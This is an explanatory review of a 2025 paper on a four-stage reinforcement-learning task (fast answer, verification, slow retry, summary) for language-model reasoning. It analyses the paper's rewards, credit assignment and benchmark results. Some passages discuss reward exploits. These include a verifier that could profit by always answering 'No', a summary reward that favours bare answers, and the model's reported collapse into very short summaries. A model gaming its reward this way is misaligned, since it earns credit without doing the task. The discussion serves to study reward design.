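# "Thinker: Learning to Think Fast and Slow" by Stephen Chung and co-authors: a four-stage training task for language model reasoning

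## Why models trained on final answers reason at such length

*Thinker: Learning to Think Fast and Slow* is a 2025 paper by Stephen Chung, Wenyu Du and Jie Fu on training language models to reason. Chung and Du list DualityRL as their affiliation and did the work at the universities of Cambridge and Hong Kong; Fu is at the Shanghai AI Lab. The three posted the first version on 27 May 2025 and a revision with somewhat different results on 16 October. The paper then appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the abstract there has the October figures.

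Chung and co-authors propose the Thinker task to address reasoning models' tendency to write far more than their problems require. In the usual training task, a model answers a question once. The Thinker task has four stages, each with its own reward: the model gives a short first answer, checks it, makes a longer second attempt if the check fails, and summarizes an attempt that worked.

### Reward for the final answer

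A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by trial and error. In its simplest question-answering form, here the standard QA task, a program draws a question $x$ from a dataset that also holds the correct answer $y^*$. The model samples a response $a$, which may run to thousands of tokens of working. The program then extracts the final answer from $a$, compares it with $y^*$, and pays a reward $R$ of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training tries to maximise

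$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y^* \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[R(a, y^*)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset. Since the reward is 1 or 0, $J$ is just the model's chance of getting a randomly drawn question right.

This formula does not include the working. A five-line proof and a five-page ramble get the same reward if both end in the right number. Much of the method's appeal is that developers need only an answer key, not worked solutions. The method also leaves the model free to find its own way of working. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made the approach famous in early 2025, learned through such training to check its steps, back up and try other routes. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour search, and complain that it is clumsy, with too much backtracking and too many hesitant checks.

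### One score for every token

Chung and co-authors trace the models' clumsy reasoning to credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long response contributed to its reward. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same question. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response receives the same advantage, and a positive advantage makes the token more probable.

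A model might be asked for the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, remainder 3 when divided by 5, and remainder 2 when divided by 7. It tries 8, which leaves the wrong remainder for 7. It tries 16, which leaves the wrong remainder for 3, and repeats the division to be sure. It tries 17, which leaves the wrong remainder for 5. Then it notices that the number must be 2 more than a multiple of 21, tries 23, and is right. If each attempt took 100 tokens and the other three responses in a group of four were wrong, the average reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the successful response has an advantage of about 1.73. That advantage applies equally to all 400 tokens, so training rewards the idea that solved the problem no more than the blind guess at 16 or the unnecessary second division.

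Chung and co-authors argue that GRPO rewards fruitless reasoning paths and uncertain checks whenever a correct answer follows them. Nothing in the training specifically teaches the model to pick a promising path early, which they call intuition, or to judge a path with confidence, which they call verification.

The standard remedy is a critic, a second network that estimates, at each token, the reward the response will eventually earn. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains such a network. If the estimate drops when the model starts on a wrong approach, training can penalize the tokens responsible. Chung and colleagues doubt that this works in practice. Because earlier studies found that PPO performs about as well as GRPO, they infer that the critic may be too inaccurate to tell good tokens from bad ones. They base this inference on overall scores and don't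 directly measure a critic's errors.

PPO's lambda setting also matters. It governs how much a token's credit depends on the critic's later estimates rather than the actual outcome. The May version uses PPO with lambda at 1 and no discounting of later rewards, so a token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. If that estimate lies between 0 and 1, no token in a correct response can receive negative credit, however good the critic. The guess at 16 would still receive positive credit, and its weakness could show up only in an average over many responses.

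Training could also push the model to be brief, by discounting rewards that arrive late or by capping response length. Chung and co-authors object that the model needs room to search. They cite studies that found strong performance depends on a long context, so a tight cap might remove useful search along with the waste.

### Is the credit to blame?

Researchers usually call the waste overthinking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured it in eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find each candidate answer in a response, and treated everything after the first as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Usually, less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage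 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The checks themselves look poor. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that self-verification made up a substantial part of the reasoning text and that most of it restated earlier steps or added irrelevant material. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reflections that only affirm what came before show more uncertainty than other reflections. This is close to what Chung and colleagues mean by a search that lacks confidence.

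Still, long reasoning is sometimes worthwhile. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, compared 14 models with their non-thinking counterparts and found that thinking took five to twenty times longer on simple queries, for little or no gain. But at the hardest level of their date-arithmetic questions, thinking raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model from 8.66% to 45.37%, a gain that simply shortening all reasoning would have lost.

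None of this establishes the cause. The worked example above covers a single response, while training averages over many. Blind guesses also appear in responses with wrong final answers, where GRPO makes them less probable. If guessing had nothing to do with success, the two effects would tend to cancel. A wasteful habit can grow in the way Chung and colleagues describe only if it occurs more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

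Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, looked for signs that training reinforces text written after the right answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format. Among responses to the same question, successful ones repeated their answers more often than failed ones. Words associated with checking became more common as training went on, including after the right answer had already appeared. They note that GRPO need not reinforce every later token, but does so when continuing correlates with success, as it did in their runs.

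They then tried to break the link with a method that finds the point where a response has reached a verified answer, cuts the thinking that follows, and ranks the edited response above the original. Across three Qwen3 models, this cut thinking to between 72% and 78% of its original length, while average accuracy rose slightly in two models and fell by about one point in the largest. A general penalty on length achieved much less, which suggests that which parts of a response get credit matters more than pressure to be short. However, ordinary GRPO also shortened the thinking of these already-trained models a little, to between 91% and 98%, so giving the whole response one score does not always make it longer. The experiment also deals only with text written after the right answer, so it does not address the guesses at 8, 16 and 17, which come earlier.

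A competing explanation is that penalizing wrong answers makes responses longer. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that when lambda is below 1, PPO's average loss on a wrong response shrinks as the response gets longer, because the penalty is spread over more tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it could never solve, and the loss fell as the responses lengthened. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives a similar effect for GRPO from its division by length. A wrong response of 400 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token that a 100-token one does. Fatemi and colleagues think this argument is too simple, but they agree that the effect is toward longer responses. They point out that when GRPO penalizes a response, it also makes the end-of-text token less probable, so the model tends to keep writing.

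Their account fits a well-documented pattern in which wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (one of the two models in the May version of the Thinker paper) averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same tendency on six benchmarks, even among responses that finished well short of the token limit. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer responses did worse within single problems too, so the pattern does not arise only because hard questions cause both length and error.

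The two accounts are compatible, because correct responses can be shorter overall and still contain more repetition of an answer already found. Fatemi and colleagues expect the pressure towards length to vanish when lambda is 1, the value in the May version, so their mechanism should not explain the difference between the Thinker task and its baseline. Chung and colleagues call poor credit assignment "a likely cause" of inefficient search, which seems about right, since the evidence supports it as one cause among several.

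The emphasis on the first idea has better support. *Re²* also truncated wrong responses and had models continue from the fragments. Most models' accuracy dropped significantly when they continued from just the first 20% of a wrong response. A model that starts badly seldom recovers, which is a reason to train the start directly.

### A fast system and a slow one

*Thinker* draws on dual-process theory from psychology, which Daniel Kahneman made widely known in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory divides human thought between two systems. Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, describe System 1 as quick, automatic and good at spotting patterns, but prone to bias. They describe System 2 as deliberate and effortful, as in a complex calculation. Chung and colleagues describe a decision as an exchange between the two. System 1 proposes an option, and System 2 tests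 it by mental simulation. If the option passes, System 2 accepts it. Otherwise, System 2 tries to refine it, and if that fails, System 1 proposes another.

The Thinker task borrows this order of events as an analogy, and the experiments do not test whether people think this way. One network with one set of weights plays the role of both systems, and the stages differ in their prompts, token budgets and rewards. Unlike the process the theory describes, the task allows one long second attempt and never returns to System 1 for a fresh idea. Following the analogy, the task puts the quick proposal and the slow check in separate responses, so a trainer can score each one without needing a critic to find the boundary between them in a single stream of text.

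### The same team's earlier attempt

The team had already divided the task more crudely in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025), a preprint posted on 4 March. They gave a model between one and five attempts at each question and told it whenever its answer was wrong. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for anything else. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way on 8,000 questions, and trained a baseline on the same questions with a single attempt at each.

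With one attempt at test time, the multi-attempt model scored 45.6% on mathematics benchmarks and the baseline scored 42.3%. With two attempts, they scored 52.5% and 43.2%. Both models were told when their first answer was wrong, which should help any model somewhat because it rules out one answer. The baseline gained only 0.9 points, so most of the multi-attempt model's 6.9-point gain must come from having learned to use the feedback. *Let's Try Again*, a related study, reports gains of up to 14% in multi-turn accuracy from training with feedback as simple as "let's try again".

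The credit problem returns when a model makes several attempts in one conversation, because a reward for the whole exchange credits the failed attempts along with the successful one. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that models learn better when each attempt receives its own credit, although a naive version favoured the first attempt over later corrections and needed recalibrating. *ReAPO* (2026) also applies each attempt's credit only to that attempt's tokens, and cites Chung and colleagues' 2025 work as an example of the older practice of spreading credit over the whole exchange.

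A more basic limit of the March design is that the model has to be told when its first answer is wrong. On a benchmark, a program with the answer key does this. A person who brings the model an unsolved problem has no key, so they can't tell when to ask for a second attempt. The Thinker task still uses the true answer during training, but at test time the model makes a second attempt only if it judges its own first answer to be wrong.

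## The four stages and their rewards

The Thinker task takes place within one conversation. Each stage opens with a new prompt, and the model can still read all the earlier prompts and responses, so the check has the first answer's working in view and the second attempt has both. In the May version, the stages have these settings, where $p$ is the recent accuracy of Fast Thinking:

| Stage | Token budget | Reward | What follows in training | What follows in use |
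|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Thinking | 1,000 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Verification | Verification |
| Verification | 6,000 | $1-p$ for "Yes" on a right answer, $p$ for "No" on a wrong one, otherwise 0 | Slow Thinking if the first answer is wrong | Slow Thinking if the verdict is "No" |
| Slow Thinking | 6,000 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Summarization if the second answer is right | Nothing |
| Summarization | 1,000 | 1 for the same answer as Slow Thinking, minus a small penalty for improbable text; 0 if under 300 tokens | Nothing | Never runs |

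In use, a question can take up to 7,000 tokens if the model accepts its first answer and up to 13,000 if it doesn't, compared with a baseline budget of 8,000. The October version describes Verification as having a small budget, which would lower both totals. Fast Thinking also stays short in that version, at fewer than 1,000 tokens according to the NeurIPS abstract.

The May version includes an example of a trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1.5B from here on) going through all four stages. The problem is to find the perimeter of a swimming pool shaped like a regular hexagon and surrounded by a path 2 metres wide with an area of 36 square metres. The hard part is working out how much longer the sides of the outer hexagon are. The apothem of a regular hexagon, the distance from its centre to the middle of a side, is $\sqrt{3}/2$ times the side. The path adds 2 metres to the apothem, so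 it adds $4/\sqrt{3}$ metres, or about 2.31, to each side. Setting the difference between the two areas to 36 then gives a perimeter of $18 - 4\sqrt{3}$, about 11.07 metres.

### Fast Thinking

The model is first prompted to answer in "concise steps", using fewer than 1,000 words, and to put the result in a box where a program can find it. The actual limit is 1,000 tokens, which is stricter because many words and most formulas take several tokens each. Generation stops at that limit, and a response cut off before it gives an answer gets no reward.

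The reward is the same as in the standard QA task, so the only real change is the tighter token limit. Chung and colleagues reason that a model with 1,000 tokens can follow only a few approaches, and that training then directly reinforces any that work. They propose to train intuition this way. The argument is stronger for hard problems than for easy ones, because an easy problem can leave room for blind guesses. The remainder puzzle in the previous section took only 400 tokens, including the guesses.

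On the pool problem, R1.5B assumed that each side grew by 4 metres, twice the width of the path, and wrote "Not sure" next to the assumption. The algebra that followed was correct, but it gave a side of $\sqrt{3} - 2$ and an impossible perimeter of $6\sqrt{3} - 12$, or about −1.6 metres. The answer received a reward of 0.

### Verification

The second prompt asks whether the answer is correct, tells the model to check each step, and requires a boxed "Yes" or "No". The model gets six times the budget it had for the answer. Chung and colleagues note that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and they want a separate reward for checking well.

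The obvious reward would be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. But if Fast Thinking were right only 10% of the time, a model could then earn 0.9 on average by writing "No" every time, without checking anything. The Thinker task prevents this by paying more for the rarer kind of correct verdict:

$$R_{\text{verify}} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{for "Yes" when the first answer is right,} \\ p & \text{for "No" when the first answer is wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

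Suppose $p$ is 0.4. A model that always writes "Yes" is correct 40% of the time and earns 0.6 for each correct answer, for an average of 0.24. A model that always writes "No" is correct 60% of the time and earns 0.4 for each correct answer, which also averages 0.24. Choosing by coin toss gives the same average. A perfect checker averages 0.48, the sum of the "Yes" and "No" averages.

In general, if a checker accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and rejects a share $b$ of the wrong ones, its average reward is $p(1-p)(a+b)$. Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones therefore count equally, however common right answers are. The reward shrinks when Fast Thinking is very good or very bad. A perfect checker's average reward is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.18 when $p$ is 0.9.

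R1.5B began its check of the pool answer with the doubtful step, whether the side should grow by 4 or by 2. It worked out the correct relationship from the apothems, calculated $18 - 4\sqrt{3}$, and rejected the first answer because it didn't match. The extracts that Chung and colleagues print contain no mention of the minus sign, which would have been enough to rule out the first answer in one line. Checking was no easier than solving here, because the model checked the answer by solving the problem again with a larger token budget.

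### Slow Thinking

The third prompt contains a statement that the first answer is incorrect, an instruction to consider possible errors and other solutions, and the question again. The reward is again 1 or 0. Chung and colleagues want this stage to teach the model to refine its answer by using what it found during the check to repair its first attempt or, if that fails, by trying something else.

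On the pool problem, little was left to correct at the Slow Thinking stage. R1.5B went back to the difference between the apothems, derived the same relationship, reached $18 - 4\sqrt{3}$ again and confirmed it with a numerical check. (The commentary in the May version misprints the increase in side length as $\sqrt{3}/4$; the worked solution correctly gives $4/\sqrt{3}$.) Chung and colleagues accurately present the run as a progression from a hasty guess to careful reasoning, but R1.5B made the decisive correction during Verification and mostly confirmed it during Slow Thinking. The second attempt can just as easily carry over mistakes from Verification, as happened in another of the paper's examples.

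A Slow Thinking response can also run to 6,000 tokens but receives a single score at the end. Dividing the task into stages does not separate the useful parts of a long second attempt from the useless ones.

### Summarization

If the second answer is right, training continues to a fourth stage. The prompt tells the model that its answer is correct, repeats the question, and asks for a concise account of the steps "excluding internal reasoning". This stage therefore runs only on problems that the model got wrong quickly and then solved slowly, where Fast Thinking can improve most. Chung and colleagues sample the summaries at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the 1 they use elsewhere, because higher temperatures gave wordier and less consistent summaries. The lower temperature makes the model favour its more probable tokens.

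The reward has two parts:

$$R_{\text{summary}} = m + c \log P(s \mid q).$$

The first part, $m$, is 1 if the summary reaches the same answer as Slow Thinking and 0 if it doesn't. The second measures how likely the model would have been to write the summary's text, $s$, in response to the Fast Thinking prompt, $q$. The constant $c$ is 0.001. The second part is meant to keep summaries close to something the model could produce in Fast Thinking. Chung and colleagues particularly wanted to discourage summaries that give the answer with no steps, because they thought a model would seldom produce the right answer that way.

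The formula does nearly the opposite. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. No term is above zero, so extra tokens can only lower the total. Suppose the terms average −0.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.6. A correct summary of 400 tokens then has a log probability of −200, loses 0.2 and earns 0.8. A summary of 800 tokens earns 0.6. A bare answer that the model would write only once in a million tries has a log probability of about −13.8, so it loses only 0.014 and earns 0.986. The bare answer would need a probability of about $10^{-87}$ to be penalized as heavily as the 400-token summary.

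Chung and colleagues report that the model sometimes collapsed into very short answers during training. They fixed this by giving no reward to any summary under 300 tokens. With that rule, the preference for brevity becomes useful, because it favours summaries not much longer than the minimum. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens would also have removed the advantage of a bare answer, since its few tokens are individually much less likely than those of a worked solution.

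Chung and colleagues tried values of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 for $c$. At 0.01, the 400-token summary would lose 2 points, twice what it earns for being correct. At 0.0001, it would lose 0.02, and the second part of the reward would hardly count.

The link between a better summary and a better first answer is less obvious. Training directly makes the summary more probable only at the end of a long conversation that already contains the solution, not when the model has seen only the question. Chung and colleagues hypothesize that the benefit carries over because the summary prompt repeats the question in the same form as the Fast Thinking prompt, so the model comes to associate the question with a short, correct solution. A more direct method would be to train the model to write its successful summaries straight after the Fast Thinking prompt. To test the value of the summary stage, the team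 trained a model without it, and that model performed worse in Fast Thinking.

R1.5B's summary of the pool problem has the right answer and a clean derivation. But the derivation follows a block of numbered reasoning in which the model gives the correct side length three times, writing "Wait, actually, the relationship is more complex" after the first and "Wait, no" after the second. The prompt didn't call for any of this. Neither part of the reward directly penalizes hesitation, and if hesitant phrases are common in Fast Thinking, the second part will barely discourage them.

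### Why each stage keeps its own reward

In reinforcement learning, a discount rate sets how much a later reward counts towards earlier actions. Chung and colleagues set it to 1 within a stage, so the reward for the verdict at the end of a check counts fully towards the check's first token. They set it to 0 between stages, so rewards from Slow Thinking don't affect the credit for Fast Thinking.

If the first stage received credit for the total reward across all stages, a model that could reliably solve a problem on the second try would do better to get the first answer wrong. With $p$ at 0.4 and a summary worth 0.8, the pool run earns 0 for the first answer, 0.4 for rejecting it, 1 for the second answer and 0.8 for the summary, or 2.2 in total. A run that gets the first answer right and accepts it earns 1 and 0.6, and in training it stops there with a total of 1.6. With the discount at 0,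 Fast Thinking receives only the reward for its own answer, which is 0 in the pool run and 1 in the other.

The drawback of this separation is that a stage gets no credit for helping later ones. A first answer that takes the right approach but slips at the end receives the same reward of 0 as nonsense, although it gives the later stages much more to work with. Likewise, the check of the pool answer received $p$ for its "No", and would have received the same for only noticing the minus sign. The check also found the correct solution, but only Slow Thinking was rewarded for it.

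### Training with the answer key, use without it

During training, Slow Thinking runs if the first answer is wrong, and otherwise the conversation ends after Verification. The model's own verdict in Verification doesn't change this and affects only that stage's reward. After training, Slow Thinking runs if the model judges its first answer to be wrong.

Chung and colleagues made this choice so that Slow Thinking would concentrate on correcting wrong answers instead of rechecking right ones. As a result, the prompt's statement that the first answer is incorrect is always true in training. In use, the statement is false whenever the model rejects a right answer, a situation that Slow Thinking was never trained on. Returning to the first answer never earned a reward in training, so the model had a strong incentive to learn to avoid it.

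An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose Fast Thinking gets 40 of 100 questions right, and Slow Thinking corrects a third of the wrong answers it receives. As a worst case, suppose also that Slow Thinking never gets back to a right answer once the check has rejected it. If the answer key decides which answers to reject, as in training, the final score is 60, which is the original 40 plus a third of the other 60. The table gives the final score when each of three different checkers replaces the answer key.

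| Checker (invented) | Right answers accepted, of 40 | Wrong answers rejected, of 60 | Repaired by Slow Thinking | Final score | Average Verification reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 36 | 45 | 15 | 51 | 0.396 |
| Strict | 30 | 54 | 18 | 48 | 0.396 |
| Very strict | 20 | 57 | 19 | 39 | 0.348 |

The very strict checker catches 95% of the errors, but the model still scores slightly lower than if it had kept all its first answers. The lenient and strict checkers get the same reward in training, yet their final scores differ by three points.

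They differ because the Verification reward depends on how often Fast Thinking is right, while the value of a "No" in use depends on how often Slow Thinking can then correct the answer. If a first answer has a 30% chance of being right and $p$ is again 0.4, rejecting it earns 0.28 on average (0.7 × 0.4) and accepting it earns 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6), so training favours rejection. But accepting it gives a right final answer 30% of the time, compared with 23% for rejecting it, because Slow Thinking corrects a third of the 70% that are wrong. If Slow Thinking could correct half of them, rejection would be the better choice, giving a right final answer 35% of the time.

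## What the mathematics results show

To compare the Thinker task with the standard QA task, Chung and colleagues trained each starting model once on each task. Their main experiments used two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B (Q1.5B) is a general base model. R1.5B has the same architecture but had already been trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek R1, so it already tended to search and self-correct.

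All runs used PPO and the same 129,000 mathematics questions from the open-source project Open-Reasoner-Zero. At each training step, the model answered 128 of these questions 32 times each. A run took about seven days on 16 A100 GPUs for either task, so neither had an advantage in computing time.

The eight benchmarks include MATH500, American competition papers (AMC23, and AIME for 2024 and 2025), olympiad problems, university-level problems (Minerva Math and CollegeMath), and science questions (GPQA Diamond). Every score is Pass@1, the percentage of questions a model gets right in one try, averaged over 16 samples. Thinker-Fast counts only the Thinker-trained model's Fast Thinking answer. The October figures are from the NeurIPS abstract, which gives a Thinker-Fast score only for Q1.5B.

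| Starting model | Version | Baseline | Thinker | Gain | Thinker-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1.5B | May | 24.9 | 27.9 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Q1.5B | October | 25.6 | 27.3 | 1.7 | 25.2 |
| R1.5B | May | 45.9 | 49.8 | 3.9 | 37.6 |
| R1.5B | October | 45.9 | 51.0 | 5.1 | – |

Leading models score far higher than this. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports 80.3% on AIME 2024 even for VibeThinker-1.5B, a model of the same size. The Thinker results are therefore useful only for comparing two ways of training.

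### How far to trust the averages

The Thinker-trained model beats the baseline in all four rows, but the size of the gain is unstable. Between May and October, it fell by almost half for Q1.5B and grew by about a third for R1.5B. Thinker-Fast beat the Q1.5B baseline by 1.9 points in May but trailed it by 0.4 points in October.

The May standard errors for these averages are between 0.10 and 0.24 points, so chance variation in the sampled answers can't explain a gain of three points. But these errors only measure how much the score varies when the same trained model answers the questions again. They don't cover differences between training runs, which could produce somewhat different models from the same starting point.

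The May and October versions give a rough idea of how large such differences might be. The Thinker-Fast score for Q1.5B changed by 1.6 points between them, although its standard error in May was only 0.1. Changed settings, such as the smaller Verification budget in October, may explain some of this. Even so, a difference of one or two points between single runs, including the October gain for Q1.5B, is weak evidence.

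The Q1.5B baseline looks reasonably strong. It scored 58.0% on MATH500 in May, and two other projects that trained the model with PPO on the standard QA task, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, reported 58% and 59%.

The R1.5B baseline looks weaker. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that DeepScaleR, another model trained from R1.5B by reinforcement learning, scored 41.6% on AIME 2024 and 30.8% on AIME 2025. The May baseline scored 35.4% and 23.8%, and the Thinker-trained model scored 35.6% and 27.7%. The comparison is imperfect because training data and testing conditions differed, but it shows that R1.5B could improve more than the baseline did.

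In the May training curves, the baseline levelled off early while the Thinker-trained model kept improving. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the Thinker task builds stronger intuition. It could also mean that their settings suited the standard QA task poorly over a long run. *JustRL* (2025) describes 3,440 steps of training with a simple recipe and fixed settings. The recipe brought two 1.5-billion-parameter models to averages of 54.5% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks, and its developers ask in the project's summary whether the field's elaborate training methods are necessary. Those averages aren't directly comparable with the table above because they cover different benchmarks, but they make an early plateau look less like an inherent limit of training on final answers.

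### Which benchmarks improved

The May scores for R1.5B show that the gain is very uneven. The gains in this table use the unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | Baseline | Thinker | Gain over baseline | Thinker-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 0.8 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.9 | 23.8 | 27.7 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.8 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 10.4 | 30.1 |
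| OlympiadBench | 37.5 | 49.2 | 54.2 | 5.0 | 40.4 |
| AMC23 | 55.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 8.9 | 59.2 |
| Minerva Math | 24.8 | 32.1 | 33.2 | 1.2 | 29.2 |
| CollegeMath | 38.9 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 41.4 |

A third of the average gain comes from GPQA Diamond, which tests science, not mathematics. Without it, the average gain drops from 3.9 to 3.0 points. GPQA questions have four options each, so blind guessing would score about 25%, and the baseline did no better. Before training, R1.5B scored 13.8%, well below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the 10.4-point gain could therefore come from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning.

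Much of the rest comes from AMC23. That benchmark has only 40 questions, so its 8.9-point gain amounts to three or four more correct answers per run. The average gain on the other six benchmarks is 2.0 points.

The May gain for Q1.5B is slightly larger without GPQA, at 3.1 points. The model gained 6.3 points on MATH500 and 3.6 on OlympiadBench. The smaller of the two May gains therefore has broader support across the mathematics benchmarks, but it is also the one that shrank in October.

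The May version includes a preliminary run with a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R7B). The Thinker-trained model averaged 58.9%, compared with 54.4% for the baseline, and scored higher on all eight benchmarks. The largest gain was again on GPQA, from 34.6% to 45.9%. The baseline scored well above chance here, so the Thinker task's advantage on GPQA also appears when the baseline isn't just guessing. Without GPQA, the average gain is 3.5 points.

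Chung and colleagues had too little computing power to train the R7B Thinker model to convergence, so it might have improved further. They compare the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run. If they chose these checkpoints using the same benchmarks, both averages are probably a little too high.

The R7B scores also leave it unclear what either kind of training added. Before training, R7B scored 37.5% on AIME 2024 and 84.1% on MATH500 in the May version. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the same model, without further training, at 55.5% and 92.8%. The token limit is a likely reason for the difference, because a model that tends to write at length will often run out of space at the 8,000 tokens allowed in the May experiments. DeepSeek's testing protocol, which *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes, allows 32,768 tokens per response.

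After Thinker training, R7B scored 55.8% and 92.8%, almost exactly the scores the survey lists for the model before any of this training. The baseline reached only 47.5% and 91.0%. On these two benchmarks, the Thinker task seems to have taught R7B to do in less space what it could already do with more. That is a useful advantage over the baseline, but it isn't evidence of new mathematical ability.

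### The short answers alone

The most striking claim in the May version is that Q1.5B does better with Fast Thinking alone than the baseline does with eight times the token budget. In the October version, Thinker-Fast scores slightly below the baseline, but within half a point of it. That result is still useful if the short answers really do use far fewer tokens.

How many tokens Fast Thinking saves depends on the length of the baseline's responses. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a closely related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer mathematics questions. They allowed 10,240 tokens, but its responses averaged 1,604 tokens across six benchmarks and 936 on MATH500. If the Q1.5B baseline's responses were of similar length, Fast Thinking would save far less than the token limits of 8,000 and 1,000 suggest.

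Relying on Fast Thinking lowers R1.5B's accuracy. In May, Thinker-Fast scored 8.3 points below the baseline on average and 24 points below it on AIME 2024, but less than a point below it on CollegeMath. Chung and colleagues say Thinker-Fast significantly outperforms R1.5B before training, averaging 37.6% compared with the untrained model's 35.3%. Almost all of that difference comes from GPQA. Without it, Thinker-Fast averages 38.6% and the untrained model 38.4%, and Thinker-Fast does worse on both AIME exams. It's fairer to say that training let R1.5B match its earlier average with an eighth of the token limit.

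In May, the later stages raised R1.5B's average by 12.3 points over Fast Thinking alone but raised Q1.5B's by only 1.1. Chung and colleagues suggest that R1.5B was already good at long reasoning and could use the larger budget. On GPQA, the later stages lowered Q1.5B's score from 26.4% to 23.7%. They must have lost more right answers there than they gained by correcting wrong ones, as the very strict checker did in the invented example above.

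### Removing or weakening a stage

In the May version of the paper, Q1.5B reached a Fast Thinking accuracy of 24.84% when trained without Summarization, compared with 26.75% when trained with it. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 27.84% without Summarization and 27.85% with it. The detailed table in the appendix shows the higher scores for Fast Thinking, so its two row labels appear to be swapped. Response length also fluctuated much more during training without Summarization.

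Without Summarization, Fast Thinking accuracy only matched the baseline's 24.88%, so the May claim about short answers depends on this stage, though the gain in final accuracy does not. Chung and colleagues infer that Slow Thinking made up for the weaker first answers. The 1.9-point drop in Fast Thinking accuracy fits their idea that summaries improve intuition, but it comes from one run with Summarization and one without, and it is barely larger than the 1.6-point change in the same score between May and October.

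In a second experiment, Chung and colleagues used the fully trained R1.5B for the later stages but took the Fast Thinking answers from earlier checkpoints. With answers from the untrained model, final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3%. With answers from the step 200 checkpoint, which were 28.9% accurate, final accuracy was 49.2%. The researchers conclude that Slow Thinking can recover from slightly flawed initial answers but not from very poor ones.

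The experiment also shows that better intuition has a limited effect on the final score. Fast Thinking improved by almost nine points from step 200 to the end of training, but this added only 0.6 points to the final score. Once the first answers are tolerable, improving them mainly helps people who use Fast Thinking alone.

The 13.5-point drop with the untrained model's answers is harder to interpret. In Slow Thinking, the model can ignore the first answer and start again, so a useless answer shouldn't lower the score this much unless something in it misleads the later stages. The untrained model's responses may also be unlike any that the trained model saw in those stages late in training. Giving the trained model an empty first answer would help to show whether the drop comes from lacking a useful first answer or from being given a harmful one.

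Neither experiment tests the effect of rewarding each stage separately, which is central to the argument about credit assignment. Testing this would require a run with the same four stages in which rewards from later stages also counted towards earlier ones.

### The cost in tokens

Some of the Thinker-trained models' advantage in May could come from being allowed up to 13,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for the baseline. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) describes this as a common problem, in which complex reasoning strategies beat simpler ones because they get more computation rather than because they are better methods.

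Chung and colleagues found that the R1.5B baseline performed best with 8,000 tokens, so they didn't hold it back with an arbitrary limit. By contrast, they set the Thinker task's token limits by rule of thumb and think that tuning them might improve its results. Still, the baseline could use 13,000 tokens by writing several shorter responses and taking the most common answer.

During training, the Thinker-trained models generally wrote longer responses than the baseline, mainly because they repeated checks in Verification. A model would check an answer, approve it, and then check it again. Chung and colleagues attribute this to their scoring program, which counts only the last boxed verdict, so a model can keep reconsidering while it has tokens left. They suggest allowing only one boxed verdict. The lack of a length penalty probably matters as well, since a check that takes 5,000 tokens earns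 the same reward as one that takes 500.

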